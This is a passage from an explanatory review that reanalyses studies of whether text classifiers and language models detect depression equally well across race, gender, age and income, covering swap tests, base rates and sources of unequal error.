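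Junias and colleagues did not rebalance the data by race because there were too few Hispanic cases. In the comparison by race, the worst-group loss raised sensitivity for Black and Hispanic participants but worsened both measures for White participants. The researchers prefer this loss to the other, and these figures clearly support that choice. Three Hispanic cases are too few to judge whether it would help Hispanic people outside the corpus.

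### Age and gender in three languages

A much larger collection of recordings comes from a study that followed people with major depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants recorded themselves talking about something they were looking forward to in the coming week and filled in the PHQ-8. For *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) transcribed the recordings automatically and used seven language models to classify them as high severity (a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more) or low severity. The transcripts averaged only about 30 words.

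| Recordings | High severity, women | High severity, men | Low severity, women | Low severity, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,193 | 360 | 1,025 | 312 |
| Spanish | 319 | 140 | 192 | 161 |
| Dutch | 308 | 108 | 297 | 107 |

These are recordings, and one person could contribute several. They would still be enough for a useful comparison of men and women, at least in English, but Perez-Toro and colleagues discarded most of them to separate bias in the language models from imbalance in their own data. They built smaller datasets balanced by severity and then by age, gender, or both. They then trained a small classifier on each model's embeddings and compared the balanced accuracy.

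The researchers conclude that age had a more pronounced influence than gender, but their significance tests only checked whether balancing the data changed a model's overall score. The change was significant for six of the seven models when they balanced by age and gender together, for one when they balanced by age alone, and for none when they balanced by gender alone. A change in the overall score doesn't show that the model makes more errors for older people than for younger ones.

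The amount of data may also explain some of the changes. Perez-Toro and colleagues state that they used 208 recordings in every experiment and held back 15%, or about 31, for testing. On the age-balanced data, 20 of the 21 scores for single languages are multiples of 1/32, which fits that description. But all seven English scores without demographic balancing are multiples of 1/266, which suggests a test set about eight times as large. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of balancing with the effect of having fewer recordings. With 32 test recordings, a score of 62.5% has a 95% interval of about 17 points either side. When the researchers balanced the data by age, GPT-2's score in Spanish fell from 76% to 47%, which is below chance. The small dataset seems a likelier explanation for that drop than age.

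Perez-Toro and colleagues also plotted scores by age and gender. FlanT5 did best on people in their fifties and MentalBERT on people under 40. MentalBERT's scores for men and women differed by about 20 points. In a test set of 32 recordings, each of the four age groups would have about eight, including four high-severity ones. The researchers averaged five runs, which helps, but the age groups are still too small to rank. The easiest age group also differed between models, so the study gives no reason to expect that text classifiers generally do worse on older or younger people.

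An auditor could answer the question better using the full set of recordings. They could train one classifier, test it on every speaker left out of training, and report sensitivity by age and gender, with uncertainty intervals that account for repeated recordings of the same person.

### Written answers about stress

Aguirre and colleagues studied 2,607 written answers to a survey question about the biggest source of stress in the person's life and what they had done to deal with it. They took the reference labels from the 16-item Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology, a self-report questionnaire. By its cut-offs, the writers of 1,595 answers had at least minor depressive symptoms. Women wrote 1,854 of the answers and men 659. White participants wrote 1,761, Latinx participants 277, Asian Americans 246 and African Americans 221.

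In their answers, African Americans wrote more about community and religion, Asian Americans about scheduling, and White participants about family and coping methods such as yoga. The classifiers, which ranged from logistic regression to three versions of BERT, were weak predictors for everyone, with a macro-F1 between 0.55 and 0.62 on the test data.

The classifiers did best on Latinx participants and worst on Asian Americans, so an audit that compared only White participants with everyone else would have missed the largest gap. Latinx participants also had depressive symptoms more often than Asian Americans, before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Macro-F1 depends on the base rate, so some of the gap may not reflect different error rates.

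The test set contained a tenth of the responses. If it had the same mix as the full dataset, about 25 came from Asian Americans and only 6 from Asian American men, 2 of whom had no symptoms. The study's worst-case ratio also covers combinations of race and gender, so a couple of unusual answers could determine it.

Their validation results suggest this happened. In cross-validation on the other 90% of the responses, the prediction for each answer came from a model that had not been trained on it.

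| Model | Largest ratio, validation | Largest ratio, test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SGD classifier (another linear model) | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| BERT | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| ClinicalBERT | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| MentalBERT | 1.4 | 3.0 |

In validation, with nine times as many answers, the largest ratio between groups fell to between 1.2 and 1.4. Logistic regression was the most equal model in validation but the least equal in the test. Aguirre and colleagues infer that more accurate models tend to be less fair, but the test results don't follow that pattern. The validation figures, which show a fairly modest disparity, are probably closer to the truth. They could be slightly too favorable because the researchers also used validation scores to choose each model's settings.

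### Studies that report no difference

In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues interviewed 73 people over Zoom. Clinicians judged that 51 had a current or recent mental health condition, not always depression, and that 22 did not. The researchers tested whether the share of people with a condition differed by race, gender, education or age, and found no significant difference. The phrase "no statistically significant unfairness" in the study's summary refers to this result about the dataset, not to the classifiers.

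That test could have missed large differences between groups. With 73 people split into two equal groups, the minimum detectable difference in the share with a condition is about 30 percentage points. For the classifiers' errors, it would be about 31 points in sensitivity and 55 points in the false positive rate, assuming those rates are near 80% and 30%, respectively. Differences by race would be even harder to detect, because the researchers compared three groups of unequal size. They left out the two Hispanic participants.

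The classifiers' scores differed between groups. Two classifiers used only the words. One used the language model LLaMA-65B to embed the whole transcript, and its F1 was lower for Black and Asian participants than for White ones. The other used the emotions expressed in each utterance and did worse for people with 16 years of education or less, while most of the classifiers that used the face, voice or heart rate did better for them. Across all types of classifier, scores were higher for men than for women and for people aged 40 or over than for younger people.

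Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for these differences, but they calculated those values from 100 repeated splits of the same 73 people. The sample therefore doesn't show whether the classifiers are fair or unfair. The researchers also gave each group its own threshold, which brought the error rates closer together and lowered F1 by 0.06 on average, though the LLaMA classifier was an exception to this pattern.

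Weisenburger, Mullarkey and colleagues (2024) report a stronger null result in *Conversational assessment using artificial intelligence is as clinically useful as depression scales*. They recruited 393 adults through social media, and each completed a depression questionnaire and a short interview with a bot. Scores predicted from the interviews correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.73, with a mean absolute error of 3.3 points. They found no difference in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

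If 50 of the 393 people belonged to a minority group, a test comparing correlations would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the minority's correlation were about 0.46 or lower. A claim of equal performance would need an equivalence test. According to UT Austin's *AI App Proves Equal to Standard Mental Health Questionnaires in Assessing Depression*, the platform, made by Aiberry, analyzes audio and video as well as text. Good results from voice or face analysis could therefore compensate for text analysis that works less well for some groups, or the reverse.

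Results for schizophrenia are similar. *Predicting PANSS symptoms in schizophrenia spectrum disorders using speech only* used speech in several languages to predict clinicians' symptom ratings. In most analyses, errors had no significant association with age, sex or education. The one exception was a model that made larger errors for men on one symptom. The researchers say firmer conclusions would require larger samples. They also found that errors grew with severity for nearly every symptom, so a group with more severe illness would get less accurate predictions even if the model were equally accurate for equally ill people in different groups.

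### Medical records

Medical records cover far more people than interview studies do, but text has contributed almost nothing to the evidence on unequal errors. The cancer study by de Hond and colleagues shows why it is necessary to check which model a result comes from. Their best model had these AUCs by group:

| Group | AUC | 95% interval | Approximate cases in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
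| Black | 0.92 | 0.84–0.99 | 4 |
| Asian | 0.75 | 0.63–0.87 | 20 |
| White | 0.74 | 0.69–0.78 | 100 |
| Hispanic | 0.71 | 0.62–0.80 | 21 |

The last column is an estimate based on the number of cases in the whole cohort and the share of cases in the test data. The totals imply that only 12 Black patients in the cohort received a depression diagnosis, so the AUC of 0.92 depends on how the model ranked about four people. The published interval comes from a bootstrap, which is unreliable with so few cases. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives a range of about 0.74 to 1, which just reaches the figure for White patients. De Hond and colleagues also advise caution about the result because there are so few cases.

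The AUCs were almost identical for women (0.74) and men (0.73), but the model underestimated women's risk and overestimated men's. It also underestimated risk for Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients. If a clinic applied one threshold to everyone, women would need a higher true risk than men to be flagged. Sex was already among the model's inputs, and adding race did not improve calibration or AUC. The type of regression may have contributed to these errors, because it shrinks each input's weight toward zero and so can understate a real difference between groups.

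These results all come from the best model, which used only structured data and no text. The models that used only text had AUCs of 0.54 for patients' emails and 0.50 for clinicians' notes. A classifier that performs at chance has similar error rates in every group, so the researchers could not have learned anything about how language differs by comparing these models' errors by race. Adding the email scores to the structured data left the AUC at 0.74, and adding the notes instead gave 0.71.

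Only about a quarter of the patients had sent an email in the month before treatment, and those who had were more likely to be White or Asian and to have private insurance. A tool that reads messages can't flag patients who don't send any, so a clinic that relied on it would overlook them. An audit restricted to people with messages would also leave them out, and so would miss this inequality.

### Age and income in calls to an insurer

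None of the studies above compared a text classifier's errors by people's own income. The nearest evidence comes from *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (2025), which covers 2,007 telephone calls in which case managers at a US health plan asked members the PHQ-9 questions. Annotators removed that part of the calls, and a model from Ellipsis Health predicted the PHQ-8 score from the transcript and sound of the rest. Company staff were among the researchers, but they received the scores for the 671 calls in the final test only after submitting their predictions.

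The researchers used each member's ZIP code to look up the Social Vulnerability Index, which combines 16 characteristics of a neighborhood, including poverty, unemployment, crowding and lack of a vehicle. The mean absolute error rose with each step of the index, both in the calls used to refine the model and in the final test:

| Neighborhood vulnerability | Refinement calls | Error, in points | Final test calls | Error, in points |
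|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 279 | 3.76 | 150 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 617 | 3.90 | 306 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 335 | 3.98 | 162 | 4.18 |
| 4 (highest) | 102 | 4.24 | 51 | 4.57 |

The researchers describe the model's performance as consistent across groups but did not test the differences. When both sets of calls are combined, the error rises by about 0.16 points per step. If the absolute errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, which would be typical for errors of this average size, a rough 95% interval for that increase is 0.01 to 0.31. This is weak evidence of a small trend. It is a little more convincing because the groups fall in the same order in both sets, and the agreement between predicted and actual scores was also lowest in the most vulnerable neighborhoods.

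The half-point difference between the lowest and highest levels matters, even on a 24-point scale, because the model's advantage over guessing is small. Predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of nearly 5 points. With an error of 4.57, the model would do little better than that for people in the most vulnerable neighborhoods, if their scores vary as much as other people's.

The trend may not be due to how poorer people speak. The model tended to underestimate the most severe depression, so if severe depression was more common in vulnerable neighborhoods, that alone would raise the average error there. The index also describes the caller's neighborhood rather than their income, and it includes non-financial factors such as the share of residents aged 65 or over.

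The same calls provide the best evidence on age. The model's errors were smallest for members aged 65 or over in both sets (3.77 and 3.62 points) and largest for those aged 40 to 64 (4.00 and 4.32). The oldest group included 336 of the refinement calls and 144 of the test calls, whereas the three-language study had only a handful of recordings per age group. The results give no sign that the model works badly for older people, but they can't show whether it would do as well using only the text. The stress survey also recorded age, but only 114 of its 2,607 responses came from people aged 60 or over. Aguirre and colleagues compared errors only by gender and race.

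The study also reports that, in the final test, the AUC was 0.81 and the sensitivity 72% in every group by age, sex, neighborhood and type of call. These identical figures are hard to believe, because chance alone should have produced some variation, especially among the 51 people from the most vulnerable neighborhoods. The researchers may have entered the overall result in every column. The study therefore offers no usable evidence on whether the model misses more cases in poorer areas, and it has no data on race.

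Researchers who develop language-based assessments recognize the problem. In *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues warn that a model trained to measure depression may partly measure socioeconomic status or gender instead. Such a model could flag people as depressed because they write as poorer people do, and its overall correlation with depression scores would not reveal this. *Beyond rating scales*, a review that presents language models as promising psychological tests, recommends checking each model for validity and bias in its intended population before use. None of the studies above did this for age, income, race and gender together.

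Studies of other kinds of data show that socioeconomic comparisons are feasible. NIMH's *Smartphone data may not reliably predict depression risk in diverse groups* describes research that checked whether predictions were less accurate for some age, race, sex and socioeconomic groups. Its models used movement, sleep and phone use, and most participants had middle to high incomes. Lekadir, a coauthor of the depression study by Dang and colleagues, reports that standard models in four populations, which also did not use language, predicted depression more often for people with lower incomes. This difference does not establish an error, since depression may be more common among people with less money. To check for unequal errors, an auditor would have to ask participants about their income and compare how many cases the classifier misses at each level.

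## Language models as screeners, and tests that change only the stated identity

Few of the studies above included enough people with depression in each group to compare sensitivity precisely. Prompted language models can be audited with a swap test, which requires no participants from either group. The auditor gives the model the same text twice, saying once that a Black woman wrote it and once that a White man did, and checks whether the answer changes. This test can show whether a stated identity affects the answer, but not whether the model makes more mistakes on texts that Black women actually wrote.

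### Running a swap test

Ruth's two sentences about sleeping badly and ignoring her sister's calls would do as a test text. The auditor would then:

1. remove details that reveal the writer's identity or would clash with a new one;
2. write versions that differ only in a phrase such as "from a 70-year-old man" or "from a young woman";
3. give each version to the model several times, in separate sessions with the same instruction and settings;
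4. compare the answers across the versions of each text, and combine the results from many texts.

Because the auditor compares each text with itself, differences in how people write drop out. Suppose the auditor has 200 texts by people with depression. The model flags 14 of them only when the prompt says a woman wrote them, and 4 only when it says a man did. The gap in sensitivity is 10/200, or 5 percentage points, and its standard error is:

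SE = √( 14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² / 200 ) / 200 = 2.1 percentage points

If sensitivity was near 80%, comparing 200 real women with 200 real men would give a standard error of about 4 points for the difference in sensitivity. The auditor would need nearly four times as many people to match the precision of the swap test.

Changing only a patient's stated identity is hard when other details in the text imply the patient's sex. Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, adapted 30 published descriptions of patients with anorexia or bulimia, 28 of whom were women, so that each patient could be a man or a woman with a male or female partner. They had to cut references to menstruation and heights that would be implausibly short for a man. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, excluded pregnancy and other sex-linked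 complaints from its gender swaps.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some answers will change by chance. *EQUITRIAGE* checks for this by replacing a patient's name with another associated with the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If this swap changes the answer as often as a change of gender does, there is little evidence of a gender effect.

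A stated identity is also a more explicit cue than most real texts contain. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) therefore tests 24 model configurations both with the patient's race and sex stated and with only a name to suggest them.

### Sixty identities for each post

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early and very broad swap test in mental health, reported in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*. They took eight datasets, mostly of Reddit posts, and attached 60 identities to each text. Thirty-six named a single gender, race, religion, nationality, sexuality or age group, and 24 were combinations such as "Black female youth". A typical prompt stated the supposed writer's identity, gave the post, and asked for a yes or no with reasons. The researchers tested ten language models, including GPT-4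 and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, along with four smaller BERT-type models.

Newer models have since replaced all ten. Studies published in 2026 used GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, among others, and those are no longer the latest either.

The texts already had reference labels, so Wang and colleagues could count errors as well as changed answers. Because they attached every identity to the same texts, the base rate was the same for each identity and could not create a false gap. They summarized the gaps in an equalized odds score, where 0% means no difference between identities.

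No model was consistently the fairest. In classifying cancer patients' emails for depression, GPT-4 scored 10.1% and MentalRoBERTa 28.0%, where lower is fairer. On Reddit posts about stress, GPT-4 scored 38.8% and MentalRoBERTa 8.0%. GPT-4 also did much worse on the stress posts than Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (19.7%), an exception to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger language models tend to be less biased.

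The scores are hard to interpret. Four of them are exactly 50.0%, although each is an average over every kind of identity and three runs. Real gaps would be very unlikely to produce the same round number four times, so the formula may have captured something other than differences between identities. The researchers also report worse results for religion and nationality than for gender and age, but they summarized attributes with several categories using a standard deviation, which isn't directly comparable with a gap between men and women.

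One of their prompting methods may have encouraged the models to use identity. It gave three worked examples, one of which based a verdict of "no stress" partly on the writer being a Buddhist Chinese woman, whose culture supposedly emphasizes harmony. A model that followed this example by reasoning the same way would fail the swap test.

Wang and colleagues then tried four prompts meant to reduce bias. On the stress posts, GPT-4's disparity score was 38.2% with the fairer of the two ordinary prompts. Telling it to disregard the writer's identity lowered the score only to 35.4%. The most effective prompt asked it to check its diagnosis for bias and adjust it. This lowered the score to 31.6%, so most of the measured disparity remained, while F1 rose slightly, from 78.1% to 78.7%. In this experiment, leaving out the identities would have been simpler, since the researchers had added them to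 the posts themselves.

### The same symptoms, a different diagnosis

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects when a case was ambiguous. The researchers wrote short descriptions of patients with eating problems. Each began with a few sentences giving the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, income background, English proficiency and type of area, followed by clinical text that was the same for every identity.

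The researchers gave the descriptions to ten configurations from five model families: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two versions each of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4. They did not test GPT-5 or Gemini. Each model had to name a single diagnosis and give no explanation.

When the text clearly described anorexia, the models diagnosed it almost 100% of the time, whatever the identity. When the text was ambiguous, the answers depended heavily on who the patient was:

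| Stated identity | Anorexia | Major depression |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% |
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine | 7.4% | 71% |
| Men | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| High socioeconomic status | 27.2% | 40.4% |
| Low socioeconomic status | 20.1% | 46.1% |

The depression figure for Asian patients follows from the other figures. The remaining answers were other diagnoses, such as a different eating disorder. Black patients received a depression diagnosis 2.5 times as often as White patients (62% against 24.8%). McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to receive it, but their figure of 6.09 is an odds ratio.

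The averages by race combine very different results for men and women. White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, so about half of the answers for White men must have been depression. The study's odds ratios imply a rate of roughly 30% for Black men and 90% for Black women. Among men, the models therefore diagnosed depression less often in Black patients than in White patients, the opposite of the overall result. The models diagnosed anorexia in 7 of 720 answers for Latine men and 99 of 720 for Latine women, although in every other group men received that diagnosis more often than women.

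A difference between 0% and 90% on identical symptoms, pooled over ten models, is so large that a fault in the materials is worth ruling out. McCalla and colleagues state that a script inserted the same clinical text for every identity, and they have published all the descriptions so other researchers can check. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers repeated 192 descriptions on eight of the configurations with a slightly different randomness setting, 97.5% of the diagnoses were the same.

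A more basic limitation is that the study used only three ambiguous clinical texts, one in each of three writing styles, and combined them with 192 identities. Although the study has 5,760 answers, its confidence intervals don't account for how much the results might vary with other texts. It provides strong evidence that a stated identity can change a diagnosis, but it doesn't reliably show how often this would happen in practice.

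Schnepper and colleagues found a much smaller effect of stated identity. They asked GPT-4 to fill in two questionnaires for each patient. On a scale of eating disorder symptoms from 0 to 6, men averaged 5.65 and women 5.61, and sexual orientation made no significant difference either. But these scores are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for identity to have an effect. On a scale of mental quality of life from 0 to 100, men averaged 12.8 and women 15.1, a small but significant difference. As with the clear anorexia cases, a swap test that uses only severe and obvious illness may find no effect because the answers are clear whatever the patient's identity.

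### When a changed answer is a mistake

One ambiguous text published by McCalla and colleagues describes a patient who has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event, has withdrawn socially, shows little emotion, and denies being preoccupied with food or weight. The researchers intended the ambiguous cases to fit anorexia best while leaving room for other diagnoses, but a clinician could reasonably diagnose this patient with depression.

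Which group the models fail depends on which answer is treated as correct. If the correct answer is anorexia, the models missed 99% of Latine men. If it is depression, they missed every White woman, while the odds ratios imply that they caught more than 90% of Latine men. Without a reference label, a changed answer shows inconsistency but can't be used to calculate a difference in sensitivity.

A changed answer is not always a mistake even when the identity is the only thing that changed. Suppose that 10% of women and 5% of men have depression, and that a certain text is four times as likely to come from someone with depression as from someone without it, for both sexes. By Bayes' rule:

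women: odds = 4 × 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.44, or a probability of 31%

men: odds = 4 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.21, or a probability of 17%

With a threshold of 25%, a perfectly calibrated program would flag the text only if a woman wrote it. It would fail the swap test, which is based on a standard called counterfactual fairness and requires the same answer whether the writer is a man or a woman. A supporter of that standard can reply that a man shouldn't lose his chance of follow-up because other men are depressed less often than women. This is the earlier conflict between calibration and equal error rates, applied to one person.

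However, base rates do little to justify the eating-disorder results. Schnepper and colleagues cite estimates that men make up 10% to 25% of people with anorexia or bulimia, yet the models diagnosed anorexia more often in men. The two US surveys of depression also give no reason to expect far higher rates among Black Americans than among White Americans.

Cases with an agreed answer avoid part of this problem because a changed answer can count as an error, as it could for Wang and colleagues. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* attached eight combinations of race and sex to 286 published diagnostic cases and compared accuracy. With a basic prompt, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together produced ten significant differences between groups. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning produced none, although that alone doesn't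 prove equality. In both studies, the error rates are for identities that researchers attached to a text, and people who belong to those groups may write or fall ill differently.

### Accuracy on real interviews

Real people with clinical diagnoses appear in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, which used interviews with 555 adults about stressful experiences, coping and support. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms. In separate structured clinical interviews, 81 of the participants met the criteria for major depression. Five language models then had to decide from each transcript whether the person was depressed, with these results by race and age:

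| Accuracy for depression | White | Non-White | 18–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 81% | 74% | 81% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 78% | 73% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 76% | 68% | 77% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 86% | 82% | 86% | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84% | 81% | 85% | 86% | 83% |

All five models were less accurate for non-White participants, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Only about 123 participants were non-White, so the 95% interval for the largest gap runs from about −1 to 17 points. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five classified the same people. Accuracy shows no consistent pattern by age, and the oldest group has only 40 members, so the result for one person changes the group's accuracy by 2.5 points.

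Accuracy is also a weak measure here, since a program that flagged nobody would have been 85% accurate, and GPT-4.1 Mini, the most accurate model, reached 86%. If non-White participants had depression at the same rate as the others, about 18 of them had it. With sensitivity near 60%, the smallest difference in sensitivity the study could detect between White and non-White participants would be about 37 percentage points.

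The study is still more relevant to screening than any of the swap tests, because its results depend on the participants' own words and diagnoses. It presents its comparisons between groups as descriptive, which is appropriate for a sample of this size. It can't show why a gap exists, and it combines everyone who isn't White into one group.

### Simulated patients

Researchers who don't have enough real participants could use a language model to simulate patients. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026) examined how realistic such patients are. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 each filled in the PHQ-8 and other questionnaires for 120 combinations of race, gender identity, socioeconomic status and relationship status. Keough instructed the models to give answers that reflected how likely the symptoms were in each group. This produced 28,800 sets of scores.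 Keough compared only the scores of simulated patients who were not transgender with a US national health survey, because the survey did not record gender identity.

The simulated patients had higher average depression scores than real people in every group that Keough could check. About 18% of the simulated patients scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Low-income patients averaged 5.48 points above real people at the same income level, middle-income patients 3.15 points, and high-income patients 2.75 points.

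Part of the low-income result comes from the choice of comparison group. The prompt described these patients as being on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, and real low-income adults on Medicaid have higher depression scores than those who aren't. When Keough compared the simulated patients with real low-income adults on Medicaid, the excess fell to 4.21 points. That is about the same as the excess for White patients of all incomes (4.24), so the study doesn't establish that the models exaggerate depression most for low-income patients.

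The study measures how much depression the models attribute to a group when given no other information about the person. The models had no writing to interpret, so these figures are not screening errors. Those attributions could influence how a model judges an ambiguous text when the writer is identified as poor, but Keough did not test this.

The results are more useful as a warning about synthetic test data. On average, Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults in the national survey but 0.13 points lower in the simulation, where the difference was compatible with zero. An auditor who generated a test population with these models could find no racial gap because the models had not reproduced the real one. None of the 14,400 simulated patients in the main comparison scored 20 or more, so the auditor also couldn't check how well a classifier detects the most severe depression.

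Repeated runs of the same prompt put the patient in a different severity band about a third of the time. With that much random variation, a swap test that collected only one answer per version would show many changes unrelated to identity.

### Passing the swap test and failing the group

A program can pass a swap test, which changes only the writer's stated identity, and still work poorly for one group. For example, a program that only counts how often a writer uses "I", "me" and "my" would give a text the same score whether a label said the writer was Black or White. But Rai and colleagues found that these pronouns were associated with depression only among White Facebook users, so the program would be of little use for Black users.

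Language models could fail in a similar way, with subtler cues. In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, impaired daily functioning came up an average of 0.16 times in GPT-4.1 Mini's written reasons for each depression case it missed, and 0.57 times for each one it caught. If people in some group tend to describe how they keep going and leave out what they can no longer do, the model might miss more of them, and changing only the stated identity on their transcripts would not reveal the problem.

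A writer's identity may still affect a model's output when the prompt doesn't state it, because the model can sometimes infer it from the text. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to guess the race, age and gender of people who had posted on Reddit mental health forums. It inferred that one writer was Black from a mention of knotless braids. On 100 posts, its answers matched a human annotator's 94% of the time for race, 84% for age and 81% for gender. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4 made a guess where the annotator found too little evidence.

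The same study ran both kinds of test, but on the empathy of GPT-4's replies rather than on screening. For the swap test, the researchers took 11 posts from which GPT-4 could infer nothing about the writer, and added statements or hints that the writer was a Black or White man or woman. The empathy scores of the replies hardly varied. The researchers then compared replies to real, unaltered posts. Replies to the 253 posts by people whom GPT-4 had inferred to be Black scored 2% to 13% lower on empathy, depending on the prompt, than replies to posts whose writer's race it could not infer.

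An auditor who ran only the swap test would have missed that gap, but the second test doesn't prove that race caused it. The posts also differed in subject, and a post that reveals its writer's race may well be about something that calls for a different reply. Human volunteers' replies to posts by inferred Black writers also scored lower. GPT-4 guessed the writers' race, and another model scored the replies for empathy. With only 11 posts, the swap test could also have missed an effect.

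### Combining the two tests

An auditor with real texts, reference labels and self-reported identities can run both tests on the same people and separate the two effects. Let S(women's texts, "man") be the model's sensitivity on texts by women with depression when the prompt says that a man wrote them. The gap between women and men, each with their true gender stated, then splits into two parts:

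gap = [ S(women's texts, "woman") − S(women's texts, "man") ] + [ S(women's texts, "man") − S(men's texts, "man") ]

The first bracket is a swap test on women's texts. The second compares women's and men's texts under the same label. If the three sensitivities are 80%, 74% and 68%, in order of appearance, the gap is 12 points, with 6 from the label and 6 from the texts. The split may differ if the auditor holds the label at "woman" instead, so it is worth calculating both ways.

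The effects of writing style and stated identity can also cancel out. Suppose the men in a sample describe their symptoms more bluntly than the women, so a model detects 10 percentage points more of the men's cases when the stated gender is the same. If telling the model that the writer is a man lowers detection by 10 points, a comparison of real men and women would find no gap, but a test that swaps only the stated gender would find one. A clinic that used the model with men who write as the women did would miss 10 points more of the men's cases than of the women's.

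The label effect can be estimated from relatively few texts, because each text serves as its own control. Estimating the effect of the texts themselves requires enough people with depression from each group, and invented identities cannot replace them. If a tool receives only free text, the comparison of real people matters more. If it also receives a name, an intake form or a medical record, an auditor needs the swap test as well, using the identity cues that the tool will receive in practice.

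## Why errors differ between groups, and what corrections do

Two classifiers can miss depression in the same share of depressed men for different reasons, and a correction that helps one may not help the other. A developer therefore needs some idea of the cause before choosing a correction.

### Four origins of unequal error

Shah and colleagues name four possible sources of a disparity, each of which would leave different evidence: the choice of people in the training data, the labels, the fitting of the model, and the numbers that represent words.

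Selection bias means that the people in the training data differ from the people the classifier will be used on. Programs that analyze grammar, for instance, learned from Wall Street Journal articles and work best on the writing of middle-aged White men, who wrote most of them. If selection bias causes a gap in depression screening, the classifier should do worst on groups that were rare in training, and the gap should shrink as developers add training data from those groups.

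Label bias occurs when the reference labels are wrong more often in one group than in another, so replacing only the labels should change the gap in error rates. Yang and colleagues describe a healthcare program that gave White patients higher risk scores than Black patients when its developers used medical costs as the label. Using the number of active chronic conditions instead reduced the bias. They also cite a study in which White women were twice as likely as Black women to be evaluated for and diagnosed with postpartum depression. A model trained on those diagnoses could miss depression in Black women.

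Overamplification occurs when a model exaggerates a real difference, so that the difference in its predictions is larger than the difference in the training labels. In one image collection that Shah and colleagues cite, 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned women, but standard models trained on it predicted women 63% of the time. Early social media models meant to distinguish post-traumatic stress from depression mainly captured users' age and gender. Such a model should lose most of its accuracy when tested on people matched for both.

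Semantic bias comes from embeddings, which pick up associations from the text used to build them. If "she" appeared near words for sadness more often than "he" in that text, a classifier might treat "she" as a weak sign of depression. Straw and Callison-Burch looked for such links between demographic labels and psychiatric terms, according to *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*. If semantic bias causes a gap in error rates between groups, replacing "husband" with "wife" should change the score, and switching embeddings should change the gap.

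These causes often occur together, and fixing one can create another. For example, balancing a dataset by age may leave too many depressed people in a small age group, and the model will then learn to associate that age with depression.

### When the text carries less signal

A gap can also arise because one group's writing reveals less about depression. More data of the same kind can't cure this. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, provide the mathematics by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise (N) is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. Bias (B) is the extra error from using a type of model that doesn't fit the group well. Variance (V) is the extra error that depends on who happened to be in the training data. For groups 0 and 1:

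gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

A larger training set reduces variance, and a more flexible model can reduce bias, but a difference in noise between groups remains until researchers collect other kinds of information about the people being classified.

To tell these apart, a developer can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that such curves follow this form well, where n is the number of people from the group and δ is the floor:

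error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Suppose α is 2 and β is 0.5, so that a group's error is 10 points above its floor with 400 people and 2 points above it with 10,000. If the floor is 20% for everyone, a model trained on 10,000 people from the majority and 400 from a minority has errors of 22% and 30%. Recruiting 9,600 more people from the minority would close the gap. But if the minority's floor is 30%, the same recruitment would reduce its error from 40% to 32%, still 10 points above the majority's. The minority's error falls as the sample grows in both cases, so an early decline doesn't show whether more data would close the gap. Chen, Johansson and Sontag warn that the floor is hard to estimate from samples of practical size.

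To see how a missing signal affects a classifier, suppose a program scores depression only by the share of a person's words that are "I", "me" or "my", and flags anyone above 6.5%. In each of three invented groups, individual rates vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

| Group | Average rate without depression | Average rate with depression | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUC |
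|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 5% | 7% | 63% | 16% | 83% |
| Uses "I" more at every mood | 6.5% | 8.5% | 91% | 50% | 83% |
| Use doesn't change with mood | 6.5% | 6.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

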